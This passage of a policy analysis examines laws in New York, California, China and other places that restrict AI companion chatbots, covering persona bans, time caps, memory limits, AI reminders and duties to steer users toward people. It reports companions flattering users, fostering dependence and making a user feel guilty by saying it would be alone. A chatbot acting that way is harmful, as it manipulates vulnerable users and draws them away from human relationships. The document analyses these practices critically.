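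Knox and colleagues also examine a companion's tendency to make users feel protective of it. They quote a Replika user who knew the companion was "a machine set to react and respond" but worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk. The companion had told the user that it would be alone. Claims like this can make users feel obligated to software, which may compete with their obligations to people. This is a better reason to ban chatbots from claiming to have feelings than the general aim of making them less human-like.

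### New York's twelve categories

The strictest persona limits are in New York's Senate Bill 9051-B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) quotes her as saying that no company should offer children chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more". The Assembly had passed the bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

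New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) forbids operators to provide any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to users under 18, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. They fall into seven groups:

| Subject | What the chatbot or its operator may not do |
|---|---|
| Human identity | Suggest that the chatbot is a person or character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions"; deceive minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature" |
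| Relationship | State or imply "a personal relationship, professional relationship, or an authority figure role"; use any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general prohibits by regulation |
| Emotional style | Offer "personal opinions or emotional appeals"; engage in "flattery or sycophancy"; ask or comment on emotions in ways that "go beyond a direct response to a user prompt" |
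| Memory | Use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session |
| Isolation | Encourage secrecy about the conversations, self-isolation or avoiding help from professionals or appropriate adults |
| Engagement | Generate outputs that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails |
| Dangerous content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; generate sexually explicit material |

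The bill takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June and notes that the governor's approval memo could have changed the date. Operators should plan for the January date unless an amendment changes it.

The first three groups contain seven of the twelve categories and restrict the persona directly. A chatbot cannot play a boyfriend without at least implying a personal relationship, so the bill covers that role even though it does not ban romance by name. The word "implying" also covers a companion that avoids the label but says it has been thinking about the user all day.

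### Where New York's wording reaches too far

Some of the categories are fairly easy to apply, because an operator can tell whether a chatbot has claimed to feel lonely or called itself a child's best friend. Others cover a lot of ordinary conversation. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection and AI, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

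The ban on personal opinions applies even when the user asks for one. If a 16-year-old asks which of two essay openings is better, the chatbot can presumably explain that one states its argument sooner, but "the second one is stronger" may count as an opinion. The ban on implying a professional relationship or an authority role could also affect a chatbot that calls itself a tutor. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*).

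Flattery is also hard to define. Washington's law targets excessive praise, but New York's text sets no threshold. Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that". A regulator could read this as encouragement or as flattery, and it also suggests that the chatbot feels pride. "You did the right thing by telling someone" would give the child much the same support without either problem. Many borderline replies could be reworded like this, so the vagueness is less of a problem than it first appears. Operators still need to know, however, that such praise is legally safe.

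The bill also applies to features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. Unlike Washington's law, it has no reasonable-measures standard. Brinsa notes that it does not expressly require a repeated pattern, so it is unclear whether one unexpected sentence would violate it. Because a language model's replies vary, testing cannot guarantee that it will never say it missed someone. An operator worried about liability could make its chatbot blander than lawmakers intend, or exclude minors.

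The attorney general can make rules under the law, and could use them to publish examples and explain when isolated errors matter. The legislature has already made one useful correction by dropping an earlier version's ban on first-person pronouns from the signed text. The Business Council of New York State pointed out in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the ban would have prevented a shopping assistant from saying "I found three options for you".

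### Bans on virtual partners and relatives

China's Interim Measures restrict roles instead of individual statements, barring operators from providing minors with virtual partners or virtual relatives. This rule is easier to check than New York's list, since an inspector can open an account as a minor, look through the available characters and try to start a romance. But an operator could remove the word "girlfriend" from a character's description without changing how the character behaves, so inspectors need to test conversations as well as read descriptions.

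A virtual relative could interfere with offline relationships differently from a virtual romantic partner. A child may compare her real mother with a virtual one who is never busy or cross, and can turn to the virtual one after quarrelling with her parents. A child whose mother has died might find the same character comforting, or might find it harder to accept the loss. None of the trials discussed so far tested family personas, so the ban is a precaution.

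Roles that sound more practical than friend or partner may matter too. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions. It identified ten roles, including soulmate, coach and guardian. AI romantic partners were often linked to strong attachment and changes in mood. Signs of disruption to users' lives, including damage to offline relationships, appeared more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

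These figures come from what people chose to post, and the researchers inferred the signs of addiction from the text. People may also turn to a chatbot coach because their lives are already in disorder. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a chatbot is harmless when it avoids romance. New York's ban on professional and authority roles would cover many coaches and guardians, while China's ban lists only partners and relatives.

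### What users could lose

A less personal chatbot might fail someone in distress. The average results from Kirk and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because people found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones and felt no better after four weeks. Warm conversations improved mood immediately afterwards by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. However, the participants were a cross-section of adults, and probably few were in crisis during a session. A small average difference could hide a large one for someone in distress who is deciding whether to keep talking.

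Some evidence also suggests that coldness can hurt users. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The version at −0.5 did not provoke this reaction, so an operator can apparently make a chatbot more reserved without making it unpleasant. Such a chatbot can listen closely, acknowledge that something is painful and stay on the subject without claiming to feel anything.

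New York's limit on unprompted emotional questions is the hardest to reconcile with this. If a child writes "I can't do this any more", the chatbot has reason to ask what is wrong, and the question should count as a direct response. But if she mentions in passing that she has stopped eating lunch with anyone, she has not asked for emotional support, and a cautious operator might have the chatbot ignore the remark. The law currently exempts only certain kinds of product. It should also expressly allow questions that respond to signs of danger or serious distress.

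Limits on chatbot personas can also keep users from rehearsing offline conversations. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from a Washington technology think tank, argues that companions give people a "safe forum" for trying out sides of themselves that they hide in daily life. A shy 14-year-old might want a chatbot to play the classmate she hopes to invite to the cinema. New York's ban covers suggesting that the chatbot is a "fictional individual or character that is human", so it could prohibit this role-play even if she asked for it and knew it was pretend.

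In an experiment by Dunn and colleagues, preparing with AI made people more likely to hold a difficult conversation, which suggests that such practice can support offline relationships. The experiment did not test companions for teenagers. A narrow exception could allow role-play that the user requests for practice, as long as the chatbot steps out of the role at the end and does not resume it as a continuing relationship. The ban on flattery would improve this practice, because a simulated classmate who agrees to everything would poorly prepare the user for a real classmate's possible refusal.

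Adults have a stronger claim to choose a bond with a chatbot. Over time, 45% of the trial's participants liked their chatbot more and felt sadder to part from it, which looks much like ordinary attachment. Another 23% wanted it more while enjoying it less, so the choice is less clearly in their interest. Knox and colleagues make a similar distinction with the example of giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Neither finding justifies a ban for adults, especially as the trial found no average harm to health.

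A better rule for adults would make a reserved persona the default and offer warmer ones to anyone who asks. Large AI companies already let users choose between friendly and professional styles. The default matters because most people who use chatbots for company use general-purpose products, and may never have decided to have a companion. New York's law lets operators offer every persona feature to users they have confirmed as adults.

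The trials by Kirk and colleagues enrolled only adults, so the evidence is weakest for minors, the group that the law protects most. Researchers could not ethically give lonely children a companion designed to make them attached, but with parental consent they could ask teenagers who already use one to try a more reserved version for a few months. They could also survey teenagers in New York and neighbouring states before and after the change in New York in January, to see whether time with friends, loneliness or willingness to confide in people shifts more in New York.

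## Reminders, time limits and memory restrictions

Even a chatbot with a reserved manner can take up a teenager's whole evening. Lawmakers can limit this, whatever the chatbot's persona, by requiring notices, capping chat time, or restricting what the chatbot remembers and when the app may contact the user.

These controls leave room for other people in different ways. A reminder that the chatbot is AI or that a break is due interrupts the conversation, but relies on the user to do something else. A time limit ends the conversation, which always frees time, though the user decides how to spend it. Restricting memory makes the chatbot less like an old friend. If it has no record of yesterday's quarrel at school, the user must explain it again, and a classmate who was there becomes a better choice to talk to. Turning off notifications keeps the app from interrupting time with other people,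 as one woman's AI companion did when it messaged her while she was visiting her boyfriend.

### California's change of approach

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, relied on notices. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22602*, which gives the wording in force during 2026, an operator that knows a user is a minor must display a notification at least every three hours in a continuing interaction, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required reminders for all users and reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators narrowed the reminders to known minors and dropped the other duty.

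Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes it as part of a set of bills on children's internet use. From 1 July 2027, the final text of SB 1119 requires operators that admit children to apply four protective defaults to their accounts:

- persistent memory is off
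- push notifications are off
- a single continuous session can last no more than one hour
- the child can spend no more than two hours a day on companion chatbots under the operator's control.

Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account to the child's. The law also requires "usage reminders" and, during long conversations, a periodic notice that the chatbot is AI, but it sets no interval for either.

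Suppose a 14-year-old chats for 50 minutes before school, 50 minutes after school and 50 minutes at bedtime. She never sees SB 243's reminder, because no session lasts three hours. Even an operator that added her sessions together would count only 150 minutes. She never reaches SB 1119's one-hour session cap either. The daily cap does affect her:

50 + 50 = 100 minutes after two sessions

120 − 100 = 20 minutes left for the third

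The app stops her 20 minutes into the bedtime session, so she loses 30 minutes, or a fifth of her usual time.

The difference is greater for the heaviest users. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, mentions reports of teenagers using it for up to seven hours a day. SB 243 would require two reminders in an unbroken seven-hour session, one after three hours and one after six, while SB 1119 would cut five of the seven hours.

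SB 1119 weakens its session cap by not specifying how long a child must stay away before starting a new session. If an operator treats a two-minute pause as the end of a session, the child can use the companion for the full two hours with only that one break in the middle. A minimum gap of 30 minutes, for example, would give the child time to have dinner or call someone.

### The memory exception from age 16

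Under SB 1119, persistent memory is off for children under 16 unless a parent turns it on. The bill's definition of persistent memory excludes information the chatbot needs to keep a child safe, identify the user, follow the user's preferences or maintain device settings.

For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may store past conversations for them to reopen and continue, as long as it does not use them to build a lasting profile of the child. It may also provide these users with persistent memory by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures. The law's examples of such controls include preventing the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier conversations on high-risk topics, and limiting the number of turns in a conversation.

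A 17-year-old could therefore continue last week's chat about her band. If the operator had the required controls, the chatbot could also ask about the band in a new conversation. But if she had written about starving herself, and the operator had classed disordered eating as high-risk, the chatbot could not use memory to draw her back into that subject.

A 15-year-old may not be able to resume an old chat. The exemption of reopened conversations from the definition of memory covers only users aged 16 and over, so a cautious operator would start every conversation with a younger child without using earlier chats.

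The controls for older teenagers address the weakening of safety measures as conversations build on one another, but they don't address attachment. A chatbot that remembers a 17-year-old's friends, hopes and private jokes could comply with the controls and still become her closest confidant.

### A gap in the first half of 2027

SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July, according to *Adam's Law*, a law-firm commentary by Eichen and Leong (2026). The law also deletes SB 243's special rules for minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so those rules end in January. California will therefore have no required break reminder for minors from January to June, and the time caps and the restrictions on memory and notifications will not apply yet.

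Another bill, SB 300, would have kept the three-hour reminder in the older section of the code, but the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August (GovBuddy, *SB 300*, 2026). SB 243's general duties on disclosure and on users who express suicidal thoughts will remain in force.

Children may lose little from the missing reminder. It reaches only those who chat for three hours at a stretch, and an operator with one product for the whole country may keep it to comply with other states' laws. The same deletion also removes SB 243's protection of minors from sexually explicit images, which is a more serious loss. California's legislature could close the gap with an urgent amendment keeping the old rules until July.

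### Reminder intervals in other states

Twelve states have companion chatbot laws, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Those of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the intervals between AI reminders for eleven of them:

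| Interval | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California (until SB 1119 takes effect), Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

Washington also requires a notice at the start of each interaction, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. In Washington, the 14-year-old with three 50-minute sessions a day would see this notice three times but never see the hourly one.

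Reminders also differ in wording. According to *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), New York's reminder must state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". This is blunter than suggesting a break, and it is unclear how a lonely user would take it.

### Whether it helps to remind users that a chatbot is AI

These notices rest on the idea that people will depend less on a chatbot if they remember that it isn't human. As Michal Luria noted, nearly all users already know this. In a trial reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed public policy with a persuasive chatbot. Afterwards, 98% of the 509 who saw no AI label identified their partner as a chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw one. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group recalled seeing a label, which suggests that people pay little attention to whether one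 is there.

A political discussion is very different from a relationship, but people who are attached to companions also know that they are talking to software. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, made this point in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* and argued that reminders could even strengthen attachment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains that people confide in chatbots partly because software won't judge them or gossip about them, and that confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder that the chatbot is not human may therefore repeat the reason someone feels safe talking to it.

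This part of the argument is speculative. The researchers cite no trial in which reminders deepened attachment. A user who already knows the chatbot is software may learn nothing from another reminder, and so may not confide more.

Their concern about distress is more plausible. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, quotes a user who felt there was nobody else to confide in and wrote to a chatbot, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". That thought arose without a reminder, but a reminder in the middle of such a conversation could prompt it or make it worse. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn of a rarer and graver danger, that a reminder might lead a vulnerable person to consider suicide as a way to join the companion in its own reality. They cite one young person's final message. This case is a reason to test reminders carefully,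 but it cannot show how often reminders might have this effect.

Data & Society, a research institute, objects to relying mainly on notices that tell users a chatbot is not human. The people it interviewed, who use chatbots for emotional support, already knew this and still found comfort in the conversations. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) concludes that such notices are not the most effective way to reduce isolation or harm, and that legislators should restrict designs that encourage dependence in users of any age.

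Oduro still recommends regular disclosures of a chatbot's limitations, its mental health risks and the signs of dependence, including during emotionally heavy exchanges. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do the most harm during those exchanges, and want researchers to find out when operators should pause them. The disagreement is partly about content. Telling someone in tears that nobody is there could hurt them, but a list of signs of dependence might be useful, though probably not until they have calmed down.

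Notices may work better when they tell users something they don't already know. In the policy trial, disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. By analogy, a companion app might do more good by showing users that they have chatted for 11 hours this week than by repeating that the companion is AI. SB 243 put the break reminder and the AI disclosure in one notification. Separating them would let an operator suggest a break without also reminding a lonely child that her companion is AI.

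### Evidence on break reminders and time caps

No trial appears to have tested break reminders or time caps in companion chatbots, so the evidence comes from other products. *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026) compared four ways for young adults to take breaks from work. Nine of the 16 participants ranked plain break reminders last for long-term use. Some found them monotonous and easy to ignore, and the countdown made them anxious about time. They preferred breaks with a varied activity. People at work have tasks to return to, so the study is weak evidence about teenagers chatting in bed, but it suggests that the same pop-up every hour will soon lose its effect.

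Companies have tried reminders of their own. In late 2024, Character.AI began notifying users after an hour of use, and in August 2025, OpenAI began suggesting breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. Both companies could check their records to see whether users left after a reminder and how soon they came back. Publishing the results, including those for users who dismissed the message, could help regulators a good deal.

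The argument for a time cap is that a bond may grow through use alone. Hwang and colleagues found that engagement consistently predicted companionship, and suggest that companionship may deepen through sustained interaction even when people disclose nothing very personal. If so, a cap could slow attachment in conversations that a rule on romance or emotional questions would miss. But people who already feel attached tend to chat more, so the association does not show that shorter sessions would weaken the bond.

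Research on social media offers indirect support for limits. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reviews experiments with goal reminders, time limits, lockouts and delays. These measures reduced distraction and mindless scrolling and helped people use technology more deliberately, but also annoyed them. In the paper's own experiment, 24 people wrote short texts with a chatbot that put obstacles in their way, such as hiding its reply after 15 seconds. Every obstacle made the work slower and more demanding, and participants changed how they worked to avoid the inconvenience. Companion users may adapt to limits too, by saving their most personal conversations for the minutes they have left.

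Limits that the state imposes on minors may work less well than limits people choose. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., 2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no fall in heavy gaming afterwards. The data did not separate minors from adults, so the study could have missed a reduction among children. The result is still a reason not to assume that a legal time limit will make children chat less with AI companions.

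A hard stop can cut a child off while she is upset, and SB 1119 makes no exception to its two-hour daily limit for this. Its crisis protocol requires a referral to a helpline if she expresses suicidal thoughts, but she might instead be upset about a fight with her mother and halfway through describing it. Oduro's proposed "time-based downshifts", which reduce the intensity of the interaction, could make the stop less abrupt. For example, in the last ten minutes the chatbot could stop introducing new topics and help her decide whom to talk to next.

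### What memory and notification limits achieve

The direct evidence on memory gives little support for restricting it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory barely increased how much people saw the chatbot as a friend and had no effect on their health. Memory could matter more to a 13-year-old after two years of use than to adults after one month, but nobody has tested that.

New York's ban on using what minors disclosed in earlier sessions could also make a chatbot less helpful. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to warn her. California's definition avoids this problem by excluding information necessary for the child's safety. New York's law also leaves "session" undefined, so operators can't be sure when the chatbot must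 stop using what a minor has disclosed.

Memory can also support offline relationships. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he plans to invite a classmate to the cinema, a chatbot with memory can ask on Thursday whether he did. A narrower restriction on memory could let a chatbot remember plans involving other people but bar it from using old confidences to claim a special understanding of the user.

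Removing memory from an existing companion may upset people who are used to it. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* complained to a companion that it no longer sent messages, flowers and poems. A child whose companion loses all its memory on 1 July 2027 may feel similarly. Operators could reduce the shock by explaining the change weeks in advance.

The case for switching off notifications is stronger, even without a trial. A companion's message can arrive during a family meal, and a user who wants to chat can open the app without one. The main loser is the operator, which gets fewer return visits. But California's default mentions only push notifications, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes Character.AI characters that email users to draw them into new chats. Some of these emails might fall under a separate clause in SB 1119 against suggesting that a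 child needs to return frequently. Extending the default to every unsolicited message from a character would be simpler.

### Defaults that only a parent can change

Parents often know little about companion apps. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts about AI in parenting and teenager communities on Reddit. The two groups mentioned general-purpose assistants at similar rates, but parents mentioned companion platforms about half as often as teenagers did and wrote less about emotional support. People who post on Reddit are not typical of families, and parents may prefer to discuss other things, but the difference suggests why SB 1119 applies its protections before a parent does anything.

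The same difference makes exceptions hard to get. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which studies accounts of teenagers' reliance on companions, observes that an AI companion lets teenagers seek support without asking permission or telling anyone about a problem. A girl who values that privacy is unlikely to ask her father to link his account so that the chatbot can remember her worries, which makes the default in effect compulsory for her. Other parents may switch off every limit to end an argument, which SB 1119 allows.

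### Other chatbots and other screens

SB 1119's daily limit adds up a child's time across chatbots only when the same operator controls them. A child who reaches two hours on one company's app can spend another two on a different company's. Changing apps may not disrupt the bond for long, since Hwang and colleagues found that within a few weeks, existing companion users began to see an unfamiliar chatbot more as they saw their own companion. Turning memory off makes switching even easier, because there is no shared history to lose. A child could also avoid the limit by claiming to be an adult.

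A phone's operating system could count minutes across companion apps and apply one limit to all of them. This limit would not cover chatbots that a child used on a school laptop, and a company such as Apple or Google would learn more about which companions children use. Parents can already set device-wide limits, so legislators could begin by requiring developers to label companion apps as a category that those settings recognise.

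Even a time limit that nobody evades may not increase contact with people. The best evidence on how users would spend the freed time is indirect. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Participants who did so spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone, and they did not move to other social media.

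Companion users might behave differently, because someone who talks mainly to a chatbot may have nobody to call, whereas Facebook users already know many of the people on the site and could meet them. The effect of a time limit also depends on the hour. When the app stops the 14-year-old at bedtime, her friends may be asleep, and she may watch videos or go to sleep herself. Sleep would be good for her, but it would not bring her closer to anyone. A limit that ended an after-school session would leave her time to see people, and a parent could arrange that by setting hours of use as well as a total. SB 1119 requires controls only over total time and session length, and it does not require the message that ends a session to suggest anyone she could talk to.

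## Duties to direct users towards other people

Under a positive duty, the operator would be responsible not only for avoiding damage to users' relationships but also for helping users keep them or build new ones. For example, an app that ended a teenager's session at a time limit would also have to suggest someone she could call.

A duty to direct users towards other people needs a different justification from a ban. Knox and colleagues define harm as leaving people worse off than they would be without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one, and do not count a failure to benefit them. On that view, a chatbot that chats pleasantly with a user every evening but never mentions their friends may not have harmed anyone. But Shi and colleagues argue that ordinary use shifts people's preferences towards taking their problems to an AI rather than to a person. If so, an operator that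 points users back towards people is correcting a side effect of its own product. This argument depends on evidence for the shift, which is still preliminary.

The mildest form of the duty is a redirecting prompt, in which the chatbot encourages the user to contact or confide in another person. A chatbot can also help someone plan or rehearse a difficult conversation. Operators could go further by letting friends or family join a chat, introducing users to their peers, or, in a crisis, alerting someone the user trusts. A prompt takes little effort to add, but an operator that introduces two strangers becomes partly responsible for what they do next.

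### Three replies to one message

Suppose a 15-year-old tells her AI companion one evening that her best friend has stopped replying to her.

The companion could tell the girl that she deserves better, that some people don't know what they have, and that it will always write back. Chen and Hiniker's interviewees described similar messages from their companions, which called the relationship unique and irreplaceable. The reply is kind, but it encourages her to return to the chatbot and gives her no reason to find out why her friend went quiet.

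The companion could instead say that it is only an AI and that the girl should speak to a trusted adult or a mental health professional. This mechanical referral mentions other people, but a friend's silence is not a mental health problem, and she still doesn't know what to do about it. She may also conclude that the subject is off limits and take it to a less cautious app.

A more useful reply would acknowledge that the silence hurts and ask when the two last spoke. If the girl says they argued about a party, the chatbot can point out that her friend may be angry, embarrassed or waiting for her to write first, without claiming to know which. It can help her write a short message, such as "I miss you. Can we talk about Saturday?", and suggest finding her friend at school if no answer comes. It can also ask who else she might sit with at lunch. Then it can end the conversation so she can send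 the message.

This reply could still go wrong. If the friend has cut her off on purpose, repeated messages would make things worse, so the chatbot should suggest sending only one. If other pupils are bullying her, she needs an adult's help, and asking what happened gives her a chance to mention the bullying.

A human friend would ask the next day how it went, but California's and New York's limits on memory for minors will often prevent a chatbot from asking. The chatbot can partly compensate by suggesting that she set a reminder on her own phone.

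The example also shows that a test could easily reward the wrong reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a project for evaluating undesirable behaviour in AI, instructs an AI grader to assess "human-relationship encouragement" by checking for replies that present the chatbot as a replacement for people, imply that it understands the user better than other people can, approve of withdrawal or consistently take the user's side in conflicts. The flattering reply would probably fail, but the mechanical referral would pass along with the useful reply because the grader checks only for bad conduct.

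The same instructions exempt any user who explicitly asked the AI to play a companion, best friend or confidant. That makes sense for fiction, but a legal duty with this exemption would not cover many of the people it was meant to protect. The girl could lose that protection by choosing a character labelled "best friend".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

Both companies have written a version of this duty into the documents that guide their models. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that OpenAI revised the Model Spec to make explicit that a model should "support and respect users' real-world relationships". Two months later, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), one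 of the four main commitments is to promote real-world support "by encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources".

OpenAI requires less of its models when they talk to adults than when they talk to teenagers. *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists encouragement to seek real-world support among the extra safeguards for teenagers, while the company's instructions for conversations with adults refer to balancing safety, helpfulness and autonomy.

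In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should not try to "foster excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Claude may comfort someone who relies on it for emotional support, but it should also show that it wants them to have "other beneficial sources of support".

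They also explain why they would not simply tell the model to refer people elsewhere. They warn that a model trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this does not serve the user, might learn to protect itself at the user's expense and do the same in other situations. They cite no experiment on that particular rule, but it would produce replies like the mechanical referral to the 15-year-old.

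Relying on judgement makes a duty harder for a regulator to enforce because, as Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge, clear rules make violations easier to identify. An inspector can check whether a chatbot mentioned another person, but only a reader who understands the conversation can tell whether it did so at the right moment and in a helpful way.

These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. Both companies admit that their models sometimes behave otherwise, and both can rewrite the documents at any time. Still, either company would struggle to argue that a duty to encourage outside relationships is unrelated to its product. Even Anthropic, which writes that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection", studies how people use it for those purposes.

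### Whether redirecting prompts lead to human contact

OpenAI reports that an updated GPT-5 followed the policy 97% of the time in an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. It also reports that clinicians who reviewed 507 replies found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

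These figures measure what the chatbot wrote in 2025, not whether users contacted other people afterwards. The ratings are also uncertain, because the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed. If experts disagree on roughly a quarter of replies, a regulator should be slow to penalise an operator for a single poor reply.

The company's own sample reply is well worded, but on its own it might not lead the user to do anything about their offline relationships. When a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, the chatbot answers that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and that the user deserves connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The answer could reveal an obstacle the chatbot could help with, such as fear of being judged. But the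 chatbot doesn't name anyone the user could talk to or suggest a step they could take, and it also offers to be there at any time.

A randomised trial could show whether prompts change behaviour. An operator would show them to half of the consenting users who mention loneliness or a quarrel, and ask everyone the next day whether they had contacted someone. Suppose that 20% would have done so anyway and that the prompt raises this to 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about this many people:

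7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

A large operator could easily recruit emotionally attached users for a trial of prompts that encourage them to contact other people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At the same rate, a service with ten million weekly users would have 15,000 such users. The trial should record who stops using the app and whether they feel better or worse, since a prompt that makes lonely people feel dismissed could harm them even if it leads others to call a friend.

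There is already some evidence of this kind for helping users prepare for a conversation. In an experiment by Dunn and colleagues, such help made people more likely to go ahead with the conversation. This differs from a prompt because the participants had already identified a conversation they needed to have. The 15-year-old has too, but someone who is vaguely lonely may have no particular person in mind. A duty could therefore start with users who mention a specific person, because the chatbot can offer them practical help.

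### A companion designed to come to an end

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) goes much further than a prompt, proposing that companions should be temporary and that their endings should lead users towards people. The researchers collected posts from five Reddit communities about AI relationships, including 307,717 with usable text, and studied how people described losing a companion or giving one up. People who had chosen to end the relationship seemed better able to move on than those whose companion had changed or disappeared because of the company. One person who had left wrote that what mattered most was not staying "alone in my own head with it."

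The researchers based a four-part design on these findings and on psychological theories of grief and motivation. The companion appears as a cloud because people expect clouds to disperse.

- To give users a clear ending, the app invites them to consider finishing once they have made progress, for example by contacting a friend despite social anxiety. The companion describes the connection as having "a beginning, a middle, and an end".
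- To help users move on, the app reviews what they practised with the companion and where they have used it, such as in checking on relatives or introducing themselves to classmates.
- To keep role-play from becoming a relationship of its own, the app offers it for a particular problem, such as approaching a possible new friend at lunch. The screen says "Roleplay mode" throughout and always shows an exit button. Afterwards, the companion asks what the user learned and how they might apply it.
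- To direct users towards human relationships, the app takes them through three screens that end with a message to a real person.

The first of those three screens praises things the user did well that month, such as being patient with classmates, and suggests sharing them with a friend. The second encourages the user to contact a friend they haven't spoken to for a while, and the third lets them write the message in the app. This goes further than OpenAI's sample reply because the user ends up with a message to send.

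Poonsiriwong and colleagues drew these screens as prototypes and have not tested whether they work. The Reddit posts give only indirect support, because people who manage to leave a companion may have been less attached to it or may already have had friends to return to. Their relief does not show that others would feel the same if the app proposed the ending. Someone with few friends could take the proposal as a rejection. Knox and colleagues note that Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, upset children by dying when neglected, though some of the pets found a partner and left happily instead. They suggest that a similar happy ending might soften the end of an AI companionship, but this is also untested.

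The role-play design ends with a discussion of how to apply the practice, but a user could have that discussion every week and never approach anyone. A simple improvement would be for the chatbot to ask the user to choose a person and a time before the session ends, and to decline to repeat the same rehearsal endlessly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Koegel and colleagues on using AI to improve the empathetic statements of autistic adolescents and adults. The trial makes it plausible that practice can teach a social skill, but users who learn one may still not make friends.

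A built-in ending would be very expensive for a subscription business because it would lead users to cancel. The screens that direct users towards other people would cost much less, because someone can message a friend and keep the subscription. A legislator could require similar screens and let companies decide whether to build endings into their companions.

### Warnings, notices and engagement targets

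Shi and colleagues want regulation to address gradual changes in whom people turn to, because a single session may look harmless. One of their proposals would require operators to explain at sign-up that use may come to include emotional support, that this may reduce the user's preference for human connection, and that AI is no substitute for human connection.

This warning has an advantage over a reminder that the chatbot is AI, because it may give users new information. But most people sign up for a general-purpose chatbot to get help with work or study, and will have forgotten the warning by the time they mention an argument with their partner. The evidence is also so preliminary that the warning should use "may" and make no stronger claim.

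One proposal would have the system notify users when it detects that a task has turned into emotional support, since they might not otherwise notice that they have begun confiding in software. For example, a worker who asks for help with a tense email and then starts describing how humiliated she feels would see a brief message saying that the conversation has changed.

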